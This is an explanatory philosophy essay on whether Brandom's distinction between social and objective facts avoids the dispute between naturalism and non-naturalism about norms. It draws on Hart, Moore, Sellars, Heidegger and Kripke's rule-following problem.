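# Can social facts be told apart from objective facts without taking a side on naturalism?

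## What do "social", "objective" and "naturalism" mean in this dispute?

A norm is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect. Communities have norms for greeting a stranger, using the word "red", moving a bishop in chess and making a valid will. Their members teach these standards to children, correct one another's mistakes and argue over hard cases. Philosophers who are naturalists about norms hold that a norm is one more fact about the world, as objective as any other. Non-naturalists hold that norms differ in kind from such facts, so that no amount of information about what people do is enough by itself to establish what they ought to do.

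In *Freedom and Constraint by Norms*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom (1979) proposed a way to avoid the dispute. He argued that the difference between the social and the objective is real, but is itself a social difference. Judging this proposal requires some care with terms, because Brandom uses "social" and "objective" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, and "naturalism" can refer to several quite different doctrines.

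### Who has the last word

Brandom sorts kinds of thing by asking whose say-so, if anyone's, settles what belongs to them.

In Brandom's scheme, something is subjective if it is whatever some individual takes it to be. Pain is a useful illustration, though not one of his. If a patient sincerely takes herself to be in pain, a doctor who finds no injury has not shown that she is wrong. Not every philosopher would accept this. Dunaway's *Realism and Objectivity* describes identity theorists, who hold that pain is a particular neurophysiological state, and behaviourists, who hold that it is a complex disposition to behave. On either view, the patient could presumably be mistaken. The example only illustrates what it would be like for one person's view to settle the question.

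Something is social if it is whatever some community takes it to be. Brandom imagines a community whose members greet one another with gestures. A particular arm movement is an appropriate greeting there, he says, because the community takes it to be one: "What the community says or does, goes". Members take it to be a greeting by treating it like one, for example by returning the gesture and starting to talk, and they don't have to say that it is appropriate. Appropriate greetings are united by a response that the community makes or would make, so they need not share a shape or an angle of the arm. A greeting that nobody noticed can still have been appropriate, because the community would have responded to it.

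This still allows individuals to be wrong. A newcomer who raises the wrong hand may be sure that he has greeted everyone when he has not. A community can also take something to be so without most of its members thinking so. Brandom allows for communities that leave some questions to experts, as English speakers do with the correct use of "molybdenum".

Something is objective if what it is doesn't depend on what any community or individual takes it to be. Brandom's example is the kind *galaxies more than a hundred light-years from the Earth*. A community that denied the existence of such galaxies would be wrong, even if all its members agreed. The choice of the word "galaxy" is a social matter, since English speakers could have used some other noise, but they have no authority over whether such galaxies exist.

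These definitions are of kinds, but they can be extended to facts. When someone raises an arm in greeting, it is a social fact that the gesture was a greeting and an objective fact that the hand rose forty centimetres. Calling a fact social or subjective doesn't imply that it is unreal or a matter of taste, and an outsider can be ignorant of it or get it wrong. As Dunaway stresses, "objective" is a technical term in philosophy. Social facts would also count as objective on some rival definitions.

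### Three things to say about a greeting

Suppose that the greeter, having raised an arm, remarks that the river is high today. A bystander might then say any of the following:

- "This community treats the gesture as correct."
- "The gesture is correct here."
- "What the speaker said is true."

The claim about truth is the easiest to separate from the others, and Brandom sets it aside. An utterance can be true but inappropriate, or appropriate but false, as when a competent speaker says on good grounds that the river is high and is wrong. Brandom is interested in the norms that a person must conform to in order to count as speaking the language at all. He argues that truth cannot be one of them, because then only infallible people could learn to talk. He groups the truth of an utterance with its loudness, as a feature that does not depend on how the community responds. Agreement that the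 river has risen does not make it rise, but the community does have authority over what its members *take* to be true, and Brandom thinks that a learner must probably say mostly things that the others deem true.

The other two sentences are harder to tell apart. If the correctness of a greeting consists in how the community does or would respond, then "they treat it as correct" and "it is correct here" will be true on the same occasions. But a speaker may use the first to report on a practice and the second to judge a greeting from within it, as a mother does when she corrects a child's wave.

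The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worked out this difference for rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he distinguishes two points of view on a group's rules. People who take the internal point of view accept the rules and use them to guide and criticise conduct, while those who take the external point of view observe the rules without accepting them. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart matches a kind of statement to each point of view.

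His example is a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council. A lawyer says it is valid because the council made it under powers from a statutory order. The Minister of Health made that order under powers from a statute, and what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. These are all internal statements, because the lawyer applies the standards without mentioning that anyone accepts them. The chain ends at the rule about the Queen in Parliament, since there is no further rule to test it by. If the lawyer adds that English courts and officials do in fact use that rule to identify the law, she is making an external statement, which a foreign observer with no allegiance to English law could make just as well.

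Hart denies that internal statements are disguised predictions. A judge who holds the by-law valid is giving part of the reason for his decision, not forecasting what he or his colleagues will do. Anyone who makes such a statement normally presupposes, without stating it, that the legal system is in working order, and sometimes this presupposition fails. Hart mentions the White Russian exile who still claims property under a rule of Tsarist law, though he knows that the courts in Russia no longer recognise the rule. Whatever is wrong with his claim, it is not a false report about those courts.

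The external point of view takes at least two forms. Hart describes an observer of a busy street who notes only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign of what drivers will do, much as clouds are a sign of rain, and Hart thinks such an account cannot be in terms of rules at all. Another observer might report that drivers accept the red light as a reason to stop, without accepting it as one himself. Carpentier (2023), in *Legal Statements*, calls the first observer's report a radical external statement and the second's a moderate one. "This community treats the gesture as correct" is moderate because it reports the members' standard without applying it.

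Hart's terms "acceptance" and "internal" are often misread. A person can accept a rule in Hart's sense without morally approving of it. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), points out that a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. Taking the internal point of view requires accepting the community's rules, which some of its members don't do. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" lives in the community but takes the external point of view, because he obeys its rules only to avoid penalties.

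One also can't tell the difference from the wording. Carpentier borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a meat-eater warns a vegetarian, "you ought not eat that dish". The speaker adopts a point of view he does not share, and Raz calls this a detached statement. "The gesture is correct here", in a travel guide, is probably detached in the same way.

Hart distinguishes two kinds of statement, but this does not show that norms are something over and above facts. Shapiro argues that the internal point of view gives Hart the basis for an account of legal statements that a naturalist could accept. Carpentier, following Raz, holds that the answer depends on what one already thinks a norm is. If norms are social practices, then to describe a norm is to describe a fact, but if they are objective truths about what ought to be done, nobody can describe one without saying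 that something ought to be done.

### Naturalism about norms and its denial

As Brandom defines the two sides, naturalists hold that norms are facts as objective as any others, and that we may infer what ought to be from what is. Non-naturalists hold that norms and facts are different kinds of things, and that no inference from "is" to "ought" is permissible, however complex.

Philosophers usually trace the supposed gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. For example, someone might argue, "Everyone here raises the right hand on meeting, so you ought to raise yours." The conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. It does follow if one adds the premise that a person ought to greet as people greet here, but that premise contains an "ought".

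This supports the non-naturalist less than it seems to. Michael Ridge (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, discusses the parallel inference "it is pleasant, therefore it is good". The missing premise is that whatever is pleasant is good. A non-naturalist can accept that premise, and can even hold that pleasant things are necessarily good, but must deny that it is true because goodness and pleasantness are the same property. A naturalist may assert that they are. Simply declaring that nobody can cross the gap therefore assumes what the two sides are arguing about, as W. K. Frankena objected in 1939.

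An argument for naturalism can start from Hart's remark about the rule that people must bare their heads on entering a church. An observer can establish that a group has this rule by watching whether its members generally follow it and treat lapses as faults. Hart says that no separate question about the rule's validity then remains, although one may still ask whether it is a good rule. Now suppose that two anthropologists agree about everything the members of a community do, and would do, in response to any raised arm. It is hard to see how they could still disagree about which gestures are correct greetings there. The naturalist concludes that the norm just is this body of facts about responses. This last step is doubtful, because a non-naturalist can agree that the norm never differs without some difference in the responses and still deny that the two are the same thing.

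The best-known argument on the other side is G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that any definition of "good" in natural terms leaves a question open. Someone who understands both "good" and "pleasant", for example, can grant that drinking beer is pleasant and still wonder whether it is good, whereas nobody who grants that a man is a bachelor can wonder in this way whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant" or any other natural term. Ridge notes that a naturalist might deny that the question is open. He therefore prefers a more modest version, on which the question at least *seems* open to competent speakers, and the best explanation is that it is open. But a question can seem open for other reasons. Speakers who follow a rule of grammar may not recognise it when they are shown it, and "this sentence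 breaks the rule, but is it ungrammatical?" may then seem open to them when it is not.

Moore's argument was about goodness, and it carries over to greetings only in part. The question "They would all accept this gesture as a greeting, but is it a correct greeting among them?" hardly sounds open, while "They would all accept it, but ought I to make it?" does sound open. A non-naturalist about social norms would do better to rely on the second question and the idea behind it, which is that even a full description of other people's responses does not by itself give anyone a reason to act.

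Naturalism about norms is also much narrower than the thesis that everything is part of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) draws this distinction for ethics. "Moral naturalism" most often means the view that there are objective moral facts and that these are natural facts, but it sometimes covers any view consistent with a general metaphysical naturalism. One can hold the general view and reject the specific one. J. L. Mackie thought that there are no objective values, and A. J. Ayer thought that moral sentences express approval and disapproval and do not describe anything. Neither view posits anything outside nature or offers a way to infer "ought" from "is".

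There are also mismatches in the other direction. Ridge lists eight ways philosophers have distinguished natural properties, including by whether they are the subject matter of the natural sciences, confer causal powers or figure in the laws of nature. None of the eight depends on who has the last word. Goodness, as Moore understands it, does not depend on anyone's recognition, so it would be objective by Brandom's test but not natural. Brandom's definition of naturalism also combines two claims that some philosophers separate. Nicholas Sturgeon holds that moral properties are natural but irreducible, so he could agree that norms are objective facts and still doubt that one can derive an "ought" from any description in other terms.

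Brandom avoids some of these complications by confining his argument to the norms inherent in social practices, with language as the main case, and leaving morality for another occasion. For those norms, he says, the distinction between norm and fact coincides with the distinction between social practices and objective fact. Someone who calls the correctness of a greeting social rather than objective therefore seems to agree with the non-naturalist that it is not an objective fact. But the correctness is social because of how a community responds, and the naturalist would call that response an objective fact. This raises the question of whether a person who calls a fact social rather than objective, meaning that some community has the last word about it, has already committed herself to naturalism about norms or to its denial.

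## How did Brandom try to avoid choosing between naturalism and non-naturalism?

Brandom thinks that a person can call the correctness of a greeting social without joining either side. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a performance is correct by the standards of a social practice depends only on how the community does or would respond to it.
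2. For norms of this kind, therefore, the distinction between norm and fact coincides with the distinction between the social and the objective.
3. Naturalists and non-naturalists both assume that any difference between norms and facts would have to be an objective difference.
4. They could both be wrong, because the difference between the social and the objective might itself be social.
5. People treat behaviour as social when they translate it, and as objective when they explain its causes.
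6. To translate someone's behaviour is to admit that person to one's own community, and a community settles its own membership.
7. So the difference between norms and facts is genuine, but it is social and not objective.

### Correctness as a matter of response

Brandom gives two reasons for thinking that a community's practice fixes the correct use of its language. One is that the community could just as well have used other noises. The other is a regress that he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Suppose a use of "red" is correct because it conforms to a rule, which speakers have in mind as a sentence. Speakers can apply that sentence correctly or incorrectly, so they would need another rule for applying it, and so on. Putting the rule in an inner language of thought doesn't stop the regress, because the words of that language would need rules too. Brandom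 concludes that the norms must already be present in what competent speakers do, which includes criticising one another and settling disputes about usage.

These reasons don't show that a whole community can never misapply its own standard. They show only that correct usage depends somehow on English speakers, if they could have used another noise, and that not every norm is an explicit rule, if the regress is real. To rule out communal mistakes, Brandom relies on his claim that correct greetings have only the community's response in common, which leaves no further standard for the community to misapply. He accepts that a community may therefore abandon a long-standing regularity at any time, for no reason, without making a mistake.

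The definition of "social" is also not enough to support the claim that the two distinctions coincide. Perhaps a song is popular if enough people like it. Being popular then depends on a community's responses, much as being a greeting does. But no norm is broken when a song is unpopular, so something can depend on a community's responses without being a norm. In the case of greetings, the members respond to the gesture *as correct*. Brandom says that to specify a practice is to specify what counts as the community responding to something as a correct performance. He therefore needs a way to distinguish responding to something as correct from merely liking it.

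### An assumption on both sides

Brandom thinks that naturalists and non-naturalists each have a point. His way of satisfying both is easiest to see from three claims that cannot all be true:

- There is a difference between norms and objective facts.
- There is no objective difference between them.
- Any difference between them would have to be objective.

Brandom rejects the claim that any difference between social and objective facts would have to be objective. Both sides rely on this claim when a naturalist who finds no objective difference concludes that there is no difference at all, while a non-naturalist who is sure that there is a difference concludes that it is objective.

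Some differences are real without being objective in Brandom's sense. A public holiday differs from an ordinary working day in that banks are shut, but it is a holiday only because the country treats it as one. Brandom suggests that the difference between the social and the objective is of this sort. Whether some behaviour is a set of social practices, with the norms that go with them, or only a complex regularity depends on how a community treats it. The holiday example shows that such differences are possible, but not that the difference between norms and facts is one of them.

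Brandom attributes the assumption to both naturalists and non-naturalists without quoting anyone. It fits Moore's view of goodness but not Ayer's view that moral sentences differ from factual ones in what the speaker is doing with them. Ayer isn't a counterexample, because he isn't clearly a naturalist or a non-naturalist by Brandom's definitions, but his view suggests that philosophers could already do without the assumption in 1979.

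Brandom had a closer model in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He says in a note that Sellars has made more of the distinction between an order of causes and an order of reasons than any other contemporary philosopher. He also acknowledges a debt to Richard Rorty, who was developing the same perspective in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. A seminar handout, Brandom (2026), *Sellars's Scientific Naturalism in "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man"*, collects some of the relevant passages from Sellars. Sellars holds that when we say somebody knows something, we place his state among reasons, where he can justify what he says, rather than describe him empirically. Similarly, to think of a creature as a person, whether human, dolphin or Martian, is to think of it as sharing a network of rights and duties with oneself. He says that such thoughts rehearse an intention about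 how "we" shall act, rather than classify or explain anything.

Sellars also says that "ought" is irreducible to "is", and that rebuilding talk of persons out of scientific concepts is impossible for strictly logical reasons. A non-naturalist could welcome both claims. Brandom's argument shares with Sellars's the idea that recognising a person is something one does and not only something one finds out. Brandom goes further by saying that the difference between the two orders is itself social.

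### Translating strangers and admitting them

Brandom still has to explain what it is to treat behaviour as social. For language, he says we do this by translating it. Suppose a stranger reliably makes a certain sound when something red is near. We might explain this by the stranger's physiology and training. Or we might translate the sound as "that's red" and expect the stranger to have reasons for saying so, and to take it back if the thing turns out to be orange, as we expect of one another. We could do both with the same sound. Brandom compares his view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one makes sense of a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But Brandom does not require social practices to involve beliefs or desires, and hopes to explain those in terms of practices.

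The argument requires translating and explaining to be different activities, and Brandom states his conclusion conditionally in case they aren't. But even if they are, it doesn't follow that behaviour *is* social or objective depending on whether we choose to translate or explain it. People once treated whales as fish, and this did not make whales fish. To get from how we treat a stranger's behaviour to what it is, Brandom needs something that a community cannot be wrong about when it treats it a certain way, and he uses membership in the community.

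When we translate a stranger's behaviour, we hold her to our norms, and Brandom says that in doing so we treat her as one of us. For him, who belongs to a community is a paradigm of a social matter. The community might draw the boundary in an arbitrary or inconvenient place, but it could not be mistaken about where the boundary is. Its members can still say false things about who belongs. Suppose villagers insist that the family by the river are not villagers, but correct the family's speech, hold them to their promises and take their word about the state of the road. By Brandom's test the family belongs, because the community's behaviour decides the matter.

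One might object that some communities can be wrong about who their members are. A clan that admits only the descendants of a certain ancestor, for example, could be mistaken about somebody's descent. Brandom can reply that a community may appeal to what it takes to be objective facts about a candidate, but that its final behavior determines who is a member. The clan chose descent as its test and could choose another. Still, this reply seems to imply that an impostor whom the clan has treated as a cousin for years has become a member, although the clan, on learning the truth, would probably say that he had never been one.

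It is also unclear whose treatment counts. Brandom says that whether behaviour constitutes social practices is not independent of how *any* community treats it, but he also says that the measure of social practice is *our* social practice. People on a remote island whom no outsider has ever met might greet one another and correct their children's greetings. If their behaviour becomes social practice only when we translate it, they have no social practices yet. But if their treatment of one another is enough, they already have norms, and translating them would only bring them into a larger community.

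Brandom's later paper, *Heidegger's Categories in "Being and Time"* (1983), favours the islanders. It uses a model taken from Hegel to describe how people can form a community without any outsider. Belonging to a community means being recognised by everyone one recognises as a member. To recognise someone is to treat their responses as having the same authority as one's own over what is appropriate. Recognition is also transitive by right, so a person must recognise anyone recognised by those she recognises. If Anna and Ben recognise each other, then Anna must recognise herself. She cannot count herself as a member on her own authority, because her doing so depends on Ben's recognition. Brandom compares this to chess, where a person is entitled to think herself an excellent player only if she is entitled to be thought excellent by the players she thinks excellent.

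### What the argument implies about freedom

Brandom's 1979 paper applies this argument to freedom. It begins with Kant's idea that to be free is to be constrained by norms and not merely by causes. If the difference between the two kinds of constraint is a matter of how a community treats someone, then so is freedom. "He is free insofar as he is one of us", Brandom writes, and he says that nobody is objectively free. He classifies freedom as social, like a greeting, rather than imaginary.

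On Brandom's account, a community that controls its captives with fences and drugs, and never treats anything they say as a claim or a reason, has not overlooked any objective fact about their freedom. The captives may recognise one another and be free by the standards of their own small community, but they could not point to anything that made their captors' judgement false. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to doubt that membership is entirely up to the community, or that translating people is the same as admitting them as members.

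Brandom also finds this account of freedom unsatisfactory, but for a different reason. It counts a person as free for being under any norms at all. He adds an "expressive freedom" that comes only from certain sets of norms, above all those of a language, which enable people to say things nobody has said before and to form intentions they could not otherwise have had. This addition does not change the argument about norms and facts.

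### Why the view is hard to state

In a note, Brandom remarks that his position would not readily occur to anyone who thought of the issue in terms of norms and facts. He holds that the distinction between the social and the objective is itself social, and that, for the norms in question, "social" lines up with "norm" and "objective" with "fact". Substituting those terms should give the claim that the distinction between norms and facts is normative and not factual, but it is hard to know what that means. It sounds like a denial that there is any distinction, or perhaps like a recommendation to draw one. Brandom admits the difficulty but says that this is what he is claiming, in the sense given by his own terms, "social" and "objective". He counts it as an advantage of those terms that they make the claim intelligible.

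Social practices do help, because we can ask who has the final say over the distinction between social and objective facts, just as we can ask who has the final say over what counts as a greeting. They may even suggest a meaning for "normative". If a community's treatment of behaviour settles whether it belongs to a social practice, then individuals can get this right or wrong by the community's standards. A man who regards his neighbours' greetings as mere arm movements, and never returns one, is making a mistake by his neighbours' standards.

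It is less clear that the old vocabulary was at fault. A philosopher could say that norms are one kind of fact, and then ask how they differ from other facts. Brandom later talked this way himself in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), a reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. There he distinguishes normative facts, which do not in general exist before our practices, from non-normative facts, which often do.

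### A category that settles its own boundaries

The 1983 paper also puts the argument in a more general form. It interprets Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, but starts with a short history of the classification of things as subjective, social or objective. According to Brandom, Descartes counted the mental as subjective and everything else, apart from God, as objective. Hegel then added the social, over which a community has the kind of authority that individuals have over their own minds. For example, social practice ultimately settles questions of etiquette.

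Brandom asks whether the classification of things as subjective, social or objective is itself subjective, social or objective. He says Berkeley would answer that it is subjective. Heidegger calls listing the kinds of things there are "vulgar" ontology. On Brandom's reading, asking about the status of the categories themselves is what Heidegger calls "fundamental" ontology.

The question is odd, so Brandom gives examples to show that it makes sense. Some differences are of quality and others are of quantity, and one can ask whether the difference between quality and quantity is itself one of quality or quantity. Engels, he says, took it to be quantitative. Medieval philosophers distinguished things that we can separate only in thought, such as the shape of a bronze cube and the bronze, from things that we can really separate, such as a piece of bronze and a piece of marble. They then asked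 whether this distinction was itself real or only one of thought.

His last example is the United States judiciary. The constitution gives different powers to the legislature, the executive and the judiciary, and it gives the judiciary the authority to interpret the limits of each branch's powers, including its own. Brandom calls a category "self-adjudicating" if it similarly applies to the differences between itself and other categories.

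The examples show that a category could be self-adjudicating without obvious incoherence, but not that the social category is. One could equally say that the classification is objective, because it is an objective fact that greetings depend on communities and galaxies do not, and this would make the objective category the self-adjudicating one. The judiciary also gets its special position from the constitution, so Brandom needs something that gives the social category a similar position.

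Brandom relies on a thesis he calls "pragmatism concerning authority", which holds that all matters of authority or privilege are matters of social practice, not objective fact. The three categories differ in who, if anyone, has authority over what falls under them. Since that is a matter of social practice, the differences between the categories are themselves social, and social practice determines the boundaries of all three, including the social category itself.

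Brandom's *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* attributes a version of this thesis to Rorty and describes how Rorty applied it to the mind. Rorty argued that people have the last word on what is passing through their own minds because the rest of us agree to let nothing override their sincere reports. We might one day let a brain-reading device overrule these reports, and then people would lose this authority and no longer have minds in Descartes's sense, although they would still have beliefs and desires. If Rorty is right, a patient has authority over whether she is in pain, much as an umpire has authority over whether the ball was out, because other people defer to her.

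It is harder to see how authority over objective matters could be social. In his 1983 paper, Brandom explains this using Heidegger's account of tools. We first encounter a hammer as something to hammer with, suitable or unsuitable for the job. But we can also assert that the hammer is heavy, and whether we are justified does not depend on whether its weight suits anybody's purposes. Brandom says this is because people who give and ask for reasons have stopped treating usefulness as an authority over such claims. In his reply to Habermas, he describes objective facts as having a limited authority, which we grant to them, over whether some of what we say is correct. Even this authority, he says, is "always a social category".

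On Brandom's account, we defer to things like galaxies when we treat the correctness of our claims about them as depending on what they are like. This practice depends on us, but it does not bring galaxies into existence. Brandom insists that there were photons before there were human beings, and that it was already true then that there were photons. He also repeats Abraham Lincoln's remark that if we called a horse's tail a leg, the horse would still have four legs.

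But the argument from authority has a gap. Brandom defines the social only in terms of what depends on whose responses, whereas having authority ordinarily also means being entitled to decide. If enough depositors take a bank to be about to fail and withdraw their money, it may fail, but nobody thinks they had the authority to decide whether it would. So a critic could agree that entitlement always comes from social practice and still hold that it is an objective fact which things depend on a community's responses. To answer this critic, Brandom has to show that the three categories differ in who is *entitled* to the last word, and not only in what depends on whose responses.

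Brandom also concludes that the social is "ontologically basic" because it is self-adjudicating. He later explained this sort of priority more carefully in *Dasein, the Being that Thematizes*, where he reads Heidegger as explaining the factual in terms of the normative, and explicit rules in terms of norms implicit in practice. The priority is one of explanation. To understand what it is to treat something as a plain matter of fact, we must first understand what it is to use things correctly, including the sentences with which we make assertions. It does not follow that Heidegger's world of equipment could exist by itself, with language and plain facts added later as an upper layer, and Brandom argues that Heidegger rejects this picture.

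Explanations also seem to run in the opposite direction. In his essay on Rorty, Brandom points out that the language of causes is another language people have developed, so we can ask how it arose and what it is good for. But natural creatures use language, and we can describe their use of it in terms of causes. He calls these two perspectives complementary and thinks we need to say nothing more about how they are related. But if we can describe in causal terms everything that people do when they greet and correct one another, a naturalist is likely to ask whether that description already includes their treating a greeting as correct.

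## Can a description of behaviour say what a community treats as correct?

Suppose an observer films every greeting in a village for a year and records how people respond. Sometimes they return the gesture and start to talk, and sometimes they look away or show the greeter how to do it properly. The observer also works out how the villagers would have responded to gestures that nobody made. A naturalist will say that this is a complete account of which gestures the villagers treat as correct greetings. It is also objective, since the villagers could all be wrong about what they did last year or what they would do next.

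Brandom considers a description that would list the past performances the community accepted and describe its dispositions to respond to future ones. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's tendency to break when dropped. He gives four reasons why the description would be hard to complete. But a fact can be objective even if it is hard to predict, like the weather a year from today.

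### Order, experts and changes of mind

A community's verdicts can depend on the order in which cases arise. Brandom compares social practices to case law, where a court's decision may depend on which precedents already exist. Suppose the villagers have always greeted with the right hand. A woman with a heavy basket on her right arm raises her left, and people accept it. When a man with a sore shoulder later does the same, they accept his greeting because they accepted hers. If he had come first, they might have rejected his greeting, and then hers as well.

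No simple list of acceptable gestures can capture this, but the observer can still describe how the villagers' verdicts depend on their earlier ones. Similarly, the magnetisation of a piece of iron depends on the magnetic fields it was in before, and this is an objective fact about iron. The order of cases may also leave some questions open. If nobody has yet raised a left hand, perhaps nothing settles whether doing so is correct, but then the villagers' norm is unsettled too, and the observer hasn't missed anything.

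Some members may also have special authority. Brandom imagines a tribe in which only certain people can judge whether a bride price is appropriate, so the verdict on an offer may depend on who considers it first. He adds, citing the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that a community may leave some disputes to experts it has not yet appointed. Even an observer who knew all the community's dispositions would therefore still have to predict when each case would come up and who would judge it. Brandom calls making such predictions "a formidable undertaking".

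The word "authority" raises a harder problem. The observer can record that other people's verdicts follow an elder's, but they may also follow those of a bully everyone fears. To tell the two apart, she could watch what people do when the elder or the bully is away. Perhaps they criticise anyone who ignores the elder's verdicts, but only grumble about the bully's. This helps only if she can recognise criticism, which is itself a way of treating something as incorrect.

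Brandom puts most weight on the community's freedom to abandon a past regularity without making a mistake. The villagers might all switch to the left hand tomorrow. This possibility defeats a naturalist who thinks that the norm is the regularity in the villagers' past behaviour. It does not defeat one who thinks that the norm consists in how they do or would respond, because on that view the norm changes when their responses change, just as Brandom says it does. If the switch has no cause, the observer can at best give the chance of its happening, as physicists do for the decay of an atom. (Whether a whole community could nonetheless be wrong about its own practice is a separate matter.)

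### Practices that depend on other practices

In these examples the observer knew what to look for, because she can describe returning a gesture as a movement. But the response that makes a greeting correct may itself have to be correct. Suppose a greeting is correct only if it gets a proper welcome, and a welcome is proper only if the guest accepts it by sitting down to eat. The observer can then work backwards from the meal. Brandom sees no obstacle in principle to such chains, however long, provided they end in a response that somebody can describe objectively. For a language, though, the description might require predicting everything that anyone in the community would ever do.

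Brandom also thinks the chains need not end. Suppose a bow is correct if it draws a correct nod, a nod is correct if it draws a correct smile, and a smile is correct if it draws a correct bow. The observer sees that bows draw nods, nods draw smiles and smiles draw bows. This is equally consistent with all the gestures being correct and with all of them being incorrect. He says an external account of such practices would run into a vicious regress or circle. The participants avoid this problem because they need only agree well enough about what is appropriate.

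Unlike the other three obstacles, this one threatens more than prediction. If Brandom is right, there may be no way to define each practice separately in terms of movements, but there could still be an objective fact to describe. He says that objective regularities across the whole web of practices can replace an objective test for each one, so a naturalist can say that the fact is about the whole web. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind do something similar. They can't define belief without mentioning desire, since what people do depends on both, so they define the two together by their joint relations to perception and behaviour.

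Such a definition needs the web to be connected to something outside it. Real communities have plenty of these connections, since people who greet badly may go without company or dinner. But the observer must still work out that going without dinner is a sign of disapproval and not, say, an honour. And even if she knows which gestures the villagers have accepted, she may not know which rule they are following.

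### Twenty greetings and two rules

Suppose an observer has recorded twenty greetings that the villagers accepted. Each time, the greeter raised the right hand, and fewer than ten people were present. A woman then walks into a hall where forty people are sitting and raises her right hand.

| Rule | Greetings 1–20: right hand, fewer than ten people | Greeting 21: right hand, forty people |
|---|---|---|
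| **A.** Raise the right hand. | Correct | Correct |
| **B.** Raise the right hand if fewer than ten people are present, and otherwise the left. | Correct | Incorrect |

Both rules fit all twenty greetings. If the people in the hall return the gesture, the observer will probably drop rule B, but she can't yet be sure of rule A. The right hand might be correct only for gatherings of up to a hundred people. However many greetings she records, indefinitely many rules will fit them all but differ on new cases. Brandom named this the gerrymandering problem in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Kiesselbach (2012) explains in *Constructing Commitment* that Brandom used it against the view that acting correctly is just conforming to a regular pattern of behaviour.

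The best-known version of the problem comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who found it in Wittgenstein and published it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the case. Someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" to mean not addition but another function, "quus":

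- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her earlier answers are correct for both functions. If she meant quus, she ought to answer 5 now to keep using the word as she did before.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but it is not logically impossible, so some fact about her should rule it out. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and knowledge of everything about her own mind and behaviour, so he isn't claiming that the fact is hidden. He asks which of the facts she knows makes it true that she meant plus. Remembering a general instruction for adding doesn't help, because its words could have a deviant meaning too.

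At first, the observer's difficulty is only a lack of evidence, and rule B isn't absurd, since people do behave differently in crowds. But Kripke asks what would make it true that the villagers follow rule A rather than rule B. For any particular greeting, a defender of Brandom's 1979 account can cite the community's response. If nobody ever raises a hand before forty people, though, the difference between the rules depends entirely on what the villagers *would* do, and a naturalist who accepts this answer has to rely on their dispositions.

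### Finite dispositions and dispositions to err

People's dispositions go beyond what they have done, but they are still finite. Kripke's sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for anybody to add. Nobody has a disposition to give the sum of two such numbers, because anyone who tried would die before she had grasped them. People's dispositions therefore fit both plus and the new quus.

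This may not matter much for greetings. If the villagers have no disposition to respond in any particular way to a gesture made before a billion people, a naturalist can say that the gesture would be neither correct nor incorrect. That is harder to say about addition, since most people think that two numbers have a sum whether or not anyone could work it out. The same difficulty arises for language, Brandom's main case, because it includes words like "plus".

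Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are in a sense infinite. A glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person would likewise give the sum of two enormous numbers if her dispositions could operate on them. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be the same on Alpha Centauri as it is here, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would infer that she now has the potential to become world champion.

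Jared Warren has a better reply (described in Reiland 2024, *Rule-Following II*). He builds complex dispositions out of simple ones. For example, someone who can add two digits, carry and move to the next column has simple dispositions that together produce the sum of numbers of any length. Longer numbers take her more time and paper, but don't require a larger brain. But a sceptic can still ask what makes this a disposition to repeat the steps without limit, rather than only for as many columns as she could ever reach. Reinikainen (2024) concludes in *Making Meaning* that nobody has yet found a fact that solves the problem of finitude.

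People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If she means whatever function her answers fit, she has made no mistake, because she correctly computed a function other than addition. An account based on a community has less trouble with Smith, because other people correct her. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, grants that such accounts at least offer a clear criterion, which is that a speaker is right if she agrees with the others.

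But the villagers as a group have dispositions of the same sort. At dusk they return a left-handed greeting because they mistake it for a right-handed one, and after the harvest supper they return almost any gesture. Unless all these gestures are correct, a naturalist has to say which dispositions determine which greetings are correct.

### Choosing the right dispositions

Warren's account, published in 2020, is the most discussed recent attempt to say which dispositions determine what a person means. On Berg's summary, a person means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable in normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is general if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. It is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes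 more and more independent attempts.

One could adapt these conditions to the village. The villagers would nearly always refuse a left hand if they were sober, in good light and able to look again, so their responses at dusk and after supper are errors. This seems to be the right result, but the philosopher Andrea Guardo asks why people's dispositions when sober should determine what they mean, rather than their dispositions when drunk. It would be circular to answer that sober people get things right, because the account was supposed to explain what getting things right is.

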